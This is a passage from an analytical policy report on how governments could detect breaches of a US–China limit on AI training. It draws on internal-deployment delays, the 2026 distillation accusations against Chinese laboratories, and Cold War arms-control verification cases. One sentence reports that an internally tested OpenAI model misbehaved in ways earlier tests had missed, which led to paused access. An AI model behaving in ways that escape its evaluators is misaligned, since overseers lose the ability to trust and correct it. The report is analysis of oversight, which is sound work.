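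An acceleration might show up in benchmark results before anyone understood its cause. Ho and colleagues tested this with artificial data and found that their method could usually detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months. But it also falsely detected an acceleration in an average of 38% of trials where there was none. If governments used such a test once per round as the public alarm in the earlier grim-trigger example, it would have to catch 87% of real breaches to deter cheating at δ = 0.9. The method also needs benchmark scores from recent models, which a state that had secretly automated its research would have no reason to publish.

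## Unreleased models and capability gains that cannot be traced to a cause

Developers use their newest models inside the company before anyone outside can test them. A rival that judges progress by public releases therefore has outdated information, even when nobody is cheating. Once a gain becomes public, the rival still has to work out its cause, because the same jump in test scores could come from a forbidden training run or from something the agreement allows.

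### How long developers keep models to themselves

Some of the longest known delays in releasing models date from several years ago. According to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept the reasoning model o1 secret for ten months. Secrecy was not the only reason for the GPT-4 delay, since OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further refinement before the release.

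Redwood Research thinks the gap has since narrowed, because competition pushes companies to release a model soon after they finish training and testing it. A case from 2026 fits that view. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. They describe weeks or months of internal use as normal for the most advanced models. OpenAI has also described a model it tried out internally in 2026, which was built to work alone for very long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access until it had strengthened the safeguards. Outsiders learned of this only because OpenAI chose to publish it.

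The gap could widen again. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 participants clearly addressed what laboratories would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected laboratories to keep such models internal, and 20% expected a public release. One participant predicted that companies would train a large model, keep it internal, and sell cheaper models trained on its outputs, partly so that competitors could not copy the original. Others expected commercial pressure, leaks and a culture of boasting to make new capabilities public.

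A developer that was breaking a limit would feel less pressure to release its model, since the release could expose the breach. A government that hopes to discover cheating from public models would therefore probably have to wait longer than the ordinary release delay.

New laws require some disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice all cover risks from internal use, and Maheshwari and colleagues offer developers a common format for the reports. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers disclose what their internal models can do, how staff use them, and what safeguards and oversight are in place. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" is so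 blurred that a working internal system could escape the rules entirely. Developers would also send some of the information to regulators in confidence, so Beijing would not see it, and the laws would do little to show Washington what a laboratory in China was using.

### What an unseen month is worth

Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model includes a hidden lag, and they cite METR, a research group that tests frontier models, on the gap between public and internal capabilities. METR's best-known measure can roughly convert that gap into a hidden lead. It rates a model by the length of task it can complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every d months, a delay of m months hides a 2^(m/d)-fold increase in task length. The table uses a doubling time of four months, which is close to recent estimates, as well as a faster and a slower rate.

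| Delay before outsiders see the model | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks (Mythos Preview, at least) | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 6 months | 4 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 10 months (o1) | 10 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| 12 months | 16 | 8 | 3.3 |

If a government last saw a rival's model six months ago, when it could do eight-hour tasks, then at the middle rate the rival would now have a model that could do tasks of about 23 hours. After a year, the figure would be 64 hours.

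These factors assume that the developer keeps improving its models at the trend rate while the public version stays the same. A laboratory that spent the six months testing one finished model, with nothing newer in training, would have a smaller lead. Applying the trend to secret models is also an extrapolation, because it comes mainly from models that outsiders could test.

Task length also doesn't measure power. A model that handles tasks three times as long might give an intelligence service a new kind of cyberattack, or it might only save programmers some supervision. Tests also stop distinguishing between the best models, because two models near the maximum score can look equal when one is far ahead. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that models were nearing the maximum score within months on evaluations designed to challenge AI for years.

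Under grim trigger with a discount factor of 0.95 per quarter, the earlier limit on detection lag was four quarters if the contest had a 10% chance per quarter of ending for good, and two quarters if it had a 25% chance. Ten months of secrecy, as with o1, falls between those limits. But the lag starts when the forbidden training starts, so a 90-day run before the ten months would bring the total to about thirteen months, slightly over the four-quarter limit.

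### Competing explanations for a gain

If a Chinese model suddenly matched the best American one while a training cap was in force, at least six explanations would be plausible, and several could be true at once.

| Possible cause | Does it break a cap on training compute? | Where the best evidence would be |
|---|---|---|
| A forbidden training run | Yes | Chips, power and records at the data centre |
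| A better algorithm | No | The developer's code and experiments |
| Distillation from a rival's model | Not unless training the new model exceeds the cap | Request logs at the company whose model was copied |
| Theft of a finished model | No | The victim's networks |
| Smuggled chips | Only if a run on them exceeds the cap | Sales, shipping and customs records |
| Better use of an old model | No | The software and instructions around the model |

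A cap on compute is easier to define than a limit on capability, but harder to enforce from test scores alone. Under a capability limit, the cause of a gain would hardly matter, because any route to the forbidden ability would be a breach. Under a compute cap, the rival would have to distinguish the first explanation from the other five, and much of the evidence is inside the accused laboratory.

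Finding the cause of a capability gain can greatly reduce the share of breaches a test must catch. With false alarms in 38% of trials, the benchmark test for sudden acceleration had to catch 87% of real breaches to deter cheating at δ = 0.9. If investigators could find an innocent explanation for three-quarters of the false alarms, the requirement would fall to 30%. But if they also wrongly excused half of the real breaches, the test would initially have to flag 60% of them.

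### The distillation accusations of 2026

American accusations of distillation against Chinese developers in 2026 give some idea of how such an investigation would go. Distillation broke no agreement between the two governments, but the accusers were trying to establish where a rival's progress had come from.

OpenAI warned US lawmakers in February that DeepSeek was using distillation to replicate American models. On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and said the laboratories had used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at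 once.

Anthropic identified who was behind the campaigns from internet addresses, payment patterns and other data attached to the requests. It said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

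The US government took up the charge in April, when White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in a memo that foreign entities were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts (Eadicicco, 2026, *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign*). On 16 July, Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that it tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a public ranking of text models, and critics immediately attributed its performance to distillation.

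The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory on distillation on 8 September. According to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), the agencies dated the practice to "at least late 2024" and named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai in addition to the three companies Anthropic had named. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

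Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, responded to the accusation by urging Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance (Chan (2026), *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called the claims groundless, said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In July, Beijing had itself accused American firms of training models on Chinese examples, according to AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

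The replies are consistent with each other, since a government can deny that its companies committed fraud and also regard distillation as normal. Anthropic itself calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, which American laboratories apply to their own models. It objects to false accounts and to competitors copying without permission.

### What the accusers could prove

Anthropic's case is strongest on who sent the requests. The company holds the logs, describes several independent kinds of evidence, and says other companies saw the same actors on their systems. However, it published its conclusions rather than the underlying records, so outsiders have to rely on a company that competes with those it accuses.

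It is harder to show that the laboratories used the answers for training, because only they know what went into their training data. The volume and repetition of the requests suggest that they did, as does the timing of MiniMax's requests, which Anthropic compared with MiniMax's product plans.

Anthropic said that the Chinese laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. This is the most important claim for judging China's progress, and also the least certain. Anthropic did not estimate how large that part is. To measure it, someone would have to train the same model with and without the copied answers and compare the results, and Anthropic could not run that experiment on MiniMax's model. MiniMax's progress may also have another explanation. CNAS (2026), the think tank behind the earlier estimate of chip smuggling, notes the company's claim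 that its M2.7 model was the first to help with its own training.

Anthropic also has a stake in whether Chinese gains came from copying. It supports export controls, and those controls look more effective if the gains were copied. It argued that observers had wrongly taken the gains as proof that innovation could overcome a shortage of chips. Anthropic also says that copying on this scale takes advanced chips, which gives it another argument for restricting them. The company may be right, but a government deciding how to respond would want the finding to come from someone with less to gain.

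Test results offer some indirect evidence. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), placed Kimi K3 significantly below the latest frontier models in cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. A distilled model might well acquire the skills its makers asked about most and lack others. But a company that focused on coding for commercial reasons could produce the same uneven results without distillation.

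Attribution was slow in public but sometimes faster in private. The advisory appeared more than twenty months after the date it gave for the start of the practice, whereas Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign before the resulting model came out. Anthropic could do this because the requests passed through its own systems. A secret training run or a new algorithm would leave no such record in another developer's systems, so distillation is probably easier to attribute than the cases a treaty would raise. The two governments still disagreed on the facts of the distillation case.

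It is also unclear whether the accusations changed anyone's behaviour. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that Chinese laboratories would be worried by the American plan, which relied largely on sharing information and improving defences. The episode may also make progress harder to follow, because a developer worried about copying has a reason to keep its best model internal.

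### Who can test whose models

Leading Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models (the numbers that training produces), so anyone with enough chips can run them. CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, and ran the model on its own cloud servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026) found the model's overall ability to be on par with that of GPT-5.2, an American model from December 2025.

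Published estimates of the lag vary with the date, the subject and the tests.

| Estimate | Models compared | Lag behind the American or closed frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models, overall | About 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models since January, overall | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall and in cyber | About 6 and 4 months, going by release dates |
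| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, in cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The most recent figure is from October 2026, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. For overall ability, Epoch AI (2026) calculated a gap of 8 points on its capabilities index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The choice of tests can change the estimated gap between models by months. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind, but CAISI (2026) found a gap of eight months using tests it had fixed in advance, some of them unpublished. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one set of competition mathematics problems, close to GPT-5.5's 100%, but it scored only 42% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of translating software between programming languages. A private test is more informative because developers can't prepare for it, but Beijing could not check the result. Tests can also understate what a model can do.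 For example, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

The gap is much smaller when users compare the models' answers. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and Alibaba's had 1,449 in a Stanford HAI ranking based on users' votes. Under the usual Elo formula, users would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58% of the time. A government worried about commercial competition might care about that figure, but one worried about cyberattacks should give more weight to the specialised tests.

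All these estimates compare released models. If an American developer holds its model for u months before release and a Chinese developer holds its own for c months, the real lag is the measured lag plus u minus c. A measured lag of four months would disappear if the Chinese developer waited five and a half months and the American one waited one and a half. There is no public evidence that Chinese laboratories wait that long, and they have the same competitive reason to release quickly as American ones. Still, open weights show only what a developer has chosen to share. The estimates also show how long ago a closed model reached a given score, but not how long today's best closed model will stay ahead.

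Open weights are less useful for finding the cause of a capability gain. They show how large a model is, but its training compute also depends on how much data the developer used, and the weights do not record that.

Beijing has a harder time examining finished American models. The leading ones are closed, so users can send them questions but can't download them, and the developer can change the model or restrict access at any time. Anthropic's ban on Chinese companies also covers their foreign subsidiaries. A Chinese agency that wanted to test Claude might have to use the same resellers that Anthropic accuses of serving distillers. The number of questions would hint at the purpose, since testing a model takes thousands and copying it can take millions. But an American company that noticed either would have good reason to block it.

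Chinese officials have complained more directly about monopoly than about secrecy. In its September statement, the commerce ministry accused Washington of seeking technological hegemony and a monopoly over computing power. The same day, Mao called for "open, inclusive" AI development, which implies a criticism of closed models. If the two governments negotiated over transparency, Beijing could argue that Chinese companies already publish what American ones hide. Washington could answer that American companies publish more about risks and internal use, and that nobody outside China knows what Chinese laboratories have withheld.

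### When a company breaks the limit

In the models, the players who reciprocate control their own moves. Under an AI agreement, private companies would carry out most of the restricted training runs, and their government may not know what they are doing. A rival that discovers a breach has to decide whether to blame that government.

International law sets a fairly high bar for attributing a private company's conduct to a state. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, the conduct generally counts as the state's only if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopted the conduct as its own. The September advisory claimed less than that. It said the Chinese government was likely aware of distillation, but did not say Beijing had ordered it.

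A treaty can set a stricter rule. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private organisations, which it must authorise and supervise. Under an equivalent clause for AI, a country would be in breach if any oversized training run took place there, whether or not its government knew. The rival would then have to prove only that the run took place.

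The drawback is that honest governments would sometimes breach the cap by accident. AI Frontiers counted at least a dozen American developers of frontier models. If each of twelve had a 1% chance per quarter of secretly exceeding the cap, the chance that at least one did so in a given quarter would be 11%. If the rival detected every such case and answered with grim trigger, these accidents would act like false alarms. At δ = 0.9, they would raise the chance of detection needed to deter deliberate cheating by the government from 11% to 34%.

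A rule that excused private breaches would have the opposite fault, since a government could cheat through a company and deny knowing about it. This would particularly worry Americans who see little separation between Chinese companies and the Communist Party. Chinese officials could raise a similar concern about American developers that work closely with the Pentagon.

One compromise would hold a government responsible for a private laboratory's breach but let it repair the damage by stopping the run, disclosing what happened and accepting a limited penalty. Like contrite tit-for-tat, this works only if the offender knows that it offended, so each government would have to know what its own country's laboratories are doing. The gaps in American rules on internal use suggest that the US government can't yet do so reliably.

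In the distillation dispute, both governments treated companies' conduct as partly a matter between states. Washington promised to hold foreign actors accountable, and Beijing said it would respond to measures against its companies with countermeasures. A penalty that Washington saw as law enforcement against one firm could therefore look to Beijing like the start of a new round of retaliation.

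## The conflict between monitoring and military secrecy

Much of the evidence that would distinguish a forbidden training run from a better algorithm is inside the accused laboratory. A government that had kept its word could prove it by letting its rival inspect the laboratory. It might still refuse, because inspectors who can confirm that the laboratory respected a training cap may also learn how its models work and how to attack the laboratory.

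Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this conflict the transparency–security trade-off and blame it for a substantial share of failed attempts at arms control. A deal must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal, and sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

### How the trade-off can rule out a deal

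In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. In each round, the monitor either offers a division of whatever they dispute or takes a costly step, such as war or an arms build-up, that ends the bargaining. The monitored state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to work on a new weapon. An attempt to develop the weapon costs k and succeeds with probability s. If it fails, the monitor detects it with probability d.

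Avoiding arms and conflict saves the two states a total of B, which the monitor can offer as a reward for compliance. Let G be the difference, for the arming state, between having the new weapon and being punished. With discount factor δ, cheating does not pay if

δ[s + (1 − s)d]B ≥ δsG − k.

The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, since the deal ends if the attempt succeeds or is detected. The right side is the expected gain from arming, minus its cost.

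Suppose lasting peace is worth a total of 10 points to the two states. Conflict would leave the monitor with 5 and the arming state with 3, so B is 2. The new weapon would raise the arming state's share to 7, so G is 4. If δ is 0.9, s is 30% and k is 0.1, the monitor must detect at least 35% of failed attempts. If its satellites detect only 20%, the deal requires inspectors.

Inspectors may also learn things that would help the monitor in a conflict. If each extra 10 percentage points of detection would shift 0.2 points from the arming state to the monitor in a conflict, a detection rate between 46% and 66% sustains the deal. At lower rates the arming state gains by cheating, and at higher rates the monitor would do so well in a conflict that peace can no longer satisfy both sides. If the shift is 0.4 points instead, no rate works. Peace can then satisfy both sides only up to a detection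 rate of 43%, but deterring cheating at that level of inspection would require 54%, because a state weakened by inspection has more to gain from a new weapon.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, if monitoring carried no military risk, the two states could always make a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. A state that could see everything would learn of a breach at once and be no worse placed to respond than if there had been no deal. Even a temptation as large as winning the AI contest outright would therefore block agreement only if sufficient monitoring were also dangerous. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results hold when both sides can arm.

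Two of the model's assumptions make it too favourable to an AI agreement. It assumes that a successful cheater reveals its new strength immediately to use it as leverage, but a government that had secretly trained an AI system might prefer to use it quietly. It also assumes that there are no false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest number would not change the result qualitatively, but under grim trigger each percentage-point increase in the false-alarm rate raised the required detection rate by two points.

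### Iraq, the interwar navies and the INF Treaty

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States demanded proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein did this to protect himself. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons work also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspecting it would have shown the United States how to reach him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

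Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow a battleship through years of construction. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, since a factory could switch quickly from airliners to bombers. France insisted on inspectors, but Britain refused because they would have discovered how little war material it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

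The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the main case in which the two superpowers found a safe level of inspection. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, many of which travelled on mobile launchers that satellites could lose track of. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept them itself. The final treaty allowed much narrower access, including continuous monitoring of one missile factory in each country.

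The archives show convincingly that officials worried about what inspectors might learn, but they show less clearly how often that worry decided the outcome. The arms races in the three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this figure doesn't show how much of that spending was caused by the trade-off between monitoring and secrecy. Officials also tended to call the risks of inspection mild around the time they were ready to sign, so their wish for a deal may have shaped their view of the risks.

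Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* similarly argues that verification matters only if both sides are open to a bargain. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, adds that governments negotiate for advantage as well as stability. Coe and Vaynman answer that a state seeking superiority should still prefer to get it more cheaply by agreement. This answer is weaker if the state expects an unrestrained race to leave its rival much further behind than an agreement would.

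In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman addresses the timing of arms control agreements, which the trade-off between monitoring and secrecy can't explain alone. She counts about 225 agreements since 1713 and argues that political upheaval in a rival country makes them more likely. A government that is 90% sure its rival would cheat won't sign. If a change of leadership brings that estimate closer to 50%, a deal becomes worth trying, but only with intrusive monitoring. In September 1987, Ronald Reagan's advisers were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate.

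### Telling military from civilian uses

Some technologies are much easier to inspect safely than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) rate technologies by how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. A monitor has to look more closely when the two uses look alike, and a close look reveals more information unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used. They classified 24 technologies, a few of which changed category over time.

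| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles after 1970: few obstacles to limits | Warships and aircraft: limits with restricted inspections or none |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: limits with close inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, satellites after 1970: almost no limits |

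Nuclear power stations and bomb programmes can use the same enrichment plants, so the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needed inspectors. States could accept inspections because examining a reactor reveals little about tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they did not mention any danger to the country's defences.

Vaynman and Volpe say a technology is in a "dead zone" when it is widely used and its military uses are hard to tell apart from its civilian ones. Satellites entered the dead zone in the 1970s, when spacecraft became able to dock with a satellite, either to repair it or to sabotage it. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to restrict anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time. The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has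 serious verification problems.

Washington demanded inspections in missile talks in 1964 but not in the 1970s, and the two theories give different reasons for the shift. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe credit a change in the missiles, which both countries had moved from launch pads like those of civilian rockets into hardened silos. Both changes happened, and their effects are hard to separate. The shift is relevant to AI because, if the silos mattered, governments can make a breach easier to spot by changing how they build and operate a technology, even if their sensors don't improve.

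### Placing AI on both scales

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone because military and civilian systems can share the same code, and both armed forces and companies are adopting them for many purposes. They suggest that governments regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, but admit that a state could then respond only after the damage was done.

In the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe argue that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency would fail because inspectors would have to see algorithms, training data and plans for using models. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring separate hardware or digital watermarks. The cartel would not limit how fast anyone developed AI, and it would work only if secret leads were short and brought little advantage. They expect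 AI breakthroughs to stay fairly public because companies make them, but companies already use some of their best models internally for weeks or months.

There is a good case for classifying at least one kind of AI limit differently. Vaynman and Volpe's data cover 24 technologies, but AI is not one of them. They left out technologies that only enhance weapons, such as electricity, and they describe AI as that kind of technology. Their conclusion about AI is therefore a prediction by analogy, though a reasonable one.

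A compute cap also doesn't depend on the distinction between military and commercial uses that their first scale measures. A run of 10^27 FLOP breaks a cap of 10^26 whatever its purpose. The monitor has to establish the run's size, and a site large enough to complete it in 90 days is closer to a battleship than to a computer virus in how easily it can be detected. AI would still score high on the second scale, because large data centres serve thousands of customers. On this reading, a cap on very large runs resembles limits on warships and aircraft, which states have monitored through their own intelligence or carefully restricted inspections.

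That classification may not last. If algorithmic progress makes it possible to train dangerous models on a few hundred chips, a cap low enough to prevent such training becomes as hard to monitor as a ban on biological weapons. A limit on capability or automated research would be in the dead zone from the start, because monitors would have to examine models or working practices.

### How long past breaches stayed hidden

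Known breaches of earlier treaties give some idea of how long violations go undetected when states have refused or ended close monitoring. The table includes one refusal to admit inspectors, for comparison.

| Breach | Began | Suspected | Established | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons programme | 1975, when the convention took effect | Mid-1970s; strongly from 1979–80 | 1989, through a defector; Moscow admitted it in 1992 | Private protests, then mutual visits |
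| Krasnoyarsk radar | About 1979 | 1983 | 1984–85; Moscow admitted it in 1989 | Refusal to conclude new strategic treaties until Moscow dismantled it |
| Russia's 9M729 missile | About 2008, with flight tests | By 2011 | 2013–14, in Washington's view; Moscow denies it | Protests and sanctions, then US withdrawal in 2019 |
| Russia's refusal of New START inspections | August 2022 | Immediately | Immediately | US finding of non-compliance in January 2023 |

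The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme under cover of civilian research. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Nobody outside the Soviet Union could refute this conclusively until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. He described a secret network that employed tens of thousands of people. Britain and the United States complained privately, and the two sides began visiting each other's laboratories in 1991.

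The Biological Weapons Convention is the most worrying precedent for a limit on AI capability or research. Soviet microbiologists could do forbidden work in buildings that looked civilian, and outsiders learned the extent of it from a scientist who defected fourteen years after the convention took effect. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the convention, partly because it thought inspections would endanger biodefence and commercial secrets without reliably detecting violations. American AI companies could object to inspections on the same grounds. The convention is a poor guide to very large training runs, however, because a run that draws 450 MW of power is much harder to hide than a fermenter.

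The Krasnoyarsk radar breached the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. The Soviet Union built this one deep in Siberia, facing across its own land. American satellites found it in mid-1983, about four years after construction began. Moscow claimed it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. Washington called it a probable violation in January 1984 and a definite one a year later. In 1989, Moscow agreed to dismantle it, and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze conceded that the radar had broken the treaty.

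The radar is a fair guide to how easily new data centres could be detected. It was huge, yet it went unnoticed for years, and its purpose remained in dispute even after analysts had clear pictures. The delay did little harm because the radar was still unfinished when Washington found it and never went into service. Data centres can be finished much sooner, and Colossus 2 took only twelve months to build. If a rival took four years from the start of construction to find such a site, its owner could have used it for three years, long enough for a dozen 90-day training runs.

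In November 2018, Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, explained how Russia had hidden the range of its 9M729 ground-launched cruise missile. Russia first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 km, and then from a mobile launcher to shorter distances. The INF Treaty allowed long-range tests from fixed launchers for missiles that would not be based on land, so each set of tests could look legal by itself. The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in July 2014. Russia said the missile's range was within the limit and accused the United States of violations too.

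An AI developer could use the same method by splitting a large training run into several that each stayed under the cap. The Russian case also shows that a government may achieve little even when it is certain of a violation. Washington would not reveal all its evidence for fear of exposing its sources, and Russia deployed the missile while the argument continued. The comparison is weaker on timing, because missile tests take place outdoors over several years, while a training run can finish indoors in weeks.

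INF inspections ended in 2001 because, as Vaynman and Volpe explain, the negotiators had set an end date to limit what inspectors could learn. Continuing the inspections on the same terms would probably not have led to faster detection of the 9M729 missile, because the permanent inspectors in Russia had watched a factory at Votkinsk, and a different company developed the missile.

Those inspections still achieved a lot. By mid-1991, the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under observation, and each had inspectors living outside one of the other's factories for thirteen years. The treaty made the inspectors' task easier by banning a whole class of missile, so even one such missile was a breach. A cap on the size of AI training runs, by contrast, would permit many smaller runs on the same chips. The closest parallel to INF would be a ban on operating a particular type of large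 training cluster, with inspectors at the few sites that had one.

Inspection also gives immediate warning when a country stops allowing it. Under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020. Washington knew at once when Russia refused to resume them in August 2022. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, recounts that Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency arrangements a year after invading Ukraine. An AI inspectorate would give the same immediate warning if its hosts expelled it. But Washington took almost six months to make a formal finding against Russia, and a state with enough chips already installed could complete a forbidden run within three months, before its rival had agreed on a response.

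In each of the three hidden breaches, the United States took at least five years from the start of the breach to reach a firm conclusion. In the earlier grim-trigger calculation, cooperation could survive a detection lag of up to about three years when the contest had no foreseeable end, and one year when it had a 10% chance of ending each quarter. Cold War arms control could survive longer lags because one radar or a new missile was unlikely to decide the rivalry. The sample is also biased because it omits breaches that nobody has found, which would lengthen the average lag, and cases where governments chose not to cheat because they expected to be caught.

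Washington did not always respond quickly when it knew about a breach. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violators because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Washington's handling of the biological programme fits that description, but in the Krasnoyarsk case it made its accusation within months and held up other agreements until Moscow gave in.

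### What an AI inspector could take away

An inspector with access to a model's weights might copy them, whereas inspecting a missile does not give the inspector the missile. Even without the weights, an inspector who checked how a developer had used its compute might see the training code, data choices and results of failed experiments. This information would help a rival build its own model with less compute, which could matter more than a secret shipment of chips.

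A large cloud data centre may also store customers' medical records, company accounts and government files on machines beside the ones that train models. Its owner would have to keep inspectors away from this data, but could use the same reason to hide a forbidden training run. Inspectors who were refused entry to a room would not know which it contained, much as weapons inspectors in Iraq could not tell what Saddam Hussein's palaces held when they were kept out.

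Military work raises the risk further. AI companies increasingly serve armed forces and intelligence agencies, sometimes with versions of the models they sell to the public. According to Kreps and colleagues' collection, Anthropic had put Claude in a top-secret environment by November 2024 so that the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons could assess the model's risks. A foreign inspector who studied a commercial model closely enough to find its weaknesses might also learn the weaknesses of a classified version.

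Inspectors would also learn where a site's power lines, cooling plant and network connections were, which is as useful for planning sabotage as for estimating compute. Karl Mueller observes in the same collection that transparency may reduce a rival's suspicion while increasing its ability to attack. If each government already suspects that the other would sabotage a bid for dominance, it has a strong reason to keep these details secret.

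Governments could avoid some of these dangers by relying on spies instead of inspectors. But, as AI Frontiers warned, a laboratory can't easily tell such spying from theft. Barnett and Scher point out that a balance based on sabotage needs laboratories secure enough to keep their models from terrorists and criminals, yet insecure enough for rival governments to follow their work. Nobody knows whether such a level exists. Even a laboratory with no breach to hide would lengthen the detection lag for a rival that depended on spying if it improved its defences against theft.

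### Who loses more from openness

During the Cold War, American officials believed that American openness put them at a disadvantage against the more closed Soviet Union. Coe and Vaynman found that this led Washington to favour inspections and Moscow to resist them. The same reasoning applies to China, since Beijing can already see more of American AI from outside than Washington can see of Chinese AI. Washington would therefore learn more from inspections than Beijing would.

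The United States is ahead in AI, so it has more to lose from what inspectors learn. A Chinese inspector who discovered how an American company trained its best model might save Chinese developers months of work, while an American inspector at a Chinese laboratory would usually learn less about how to build a better model. The US government's accusations that Chinese developers have distilled American models suggest that it would take this risk very seriously, and American companies would press it to do so.

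Beijing has different secrets to protect. Inspectors who counted China's smuggled chips could help Washington close the smuggling routes, and they might also learn how well Huawei's chips perform in practice. If those chips perform badly, China, like Britain in the 1930s, would have a shortage that was safer to keep hidden.

Neither government has published an assessment of these risks, so this account of their fears is an inference from their other conduct. It suggests that each would prefer an agreement requiring the disclosures the other finds hardest to make. China could ask American companies to match its release of open models. The United States could offer to declare its data centres, many of which are already publicly known, and ask China to account for every chip.

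## Observable signs that could shorten detection

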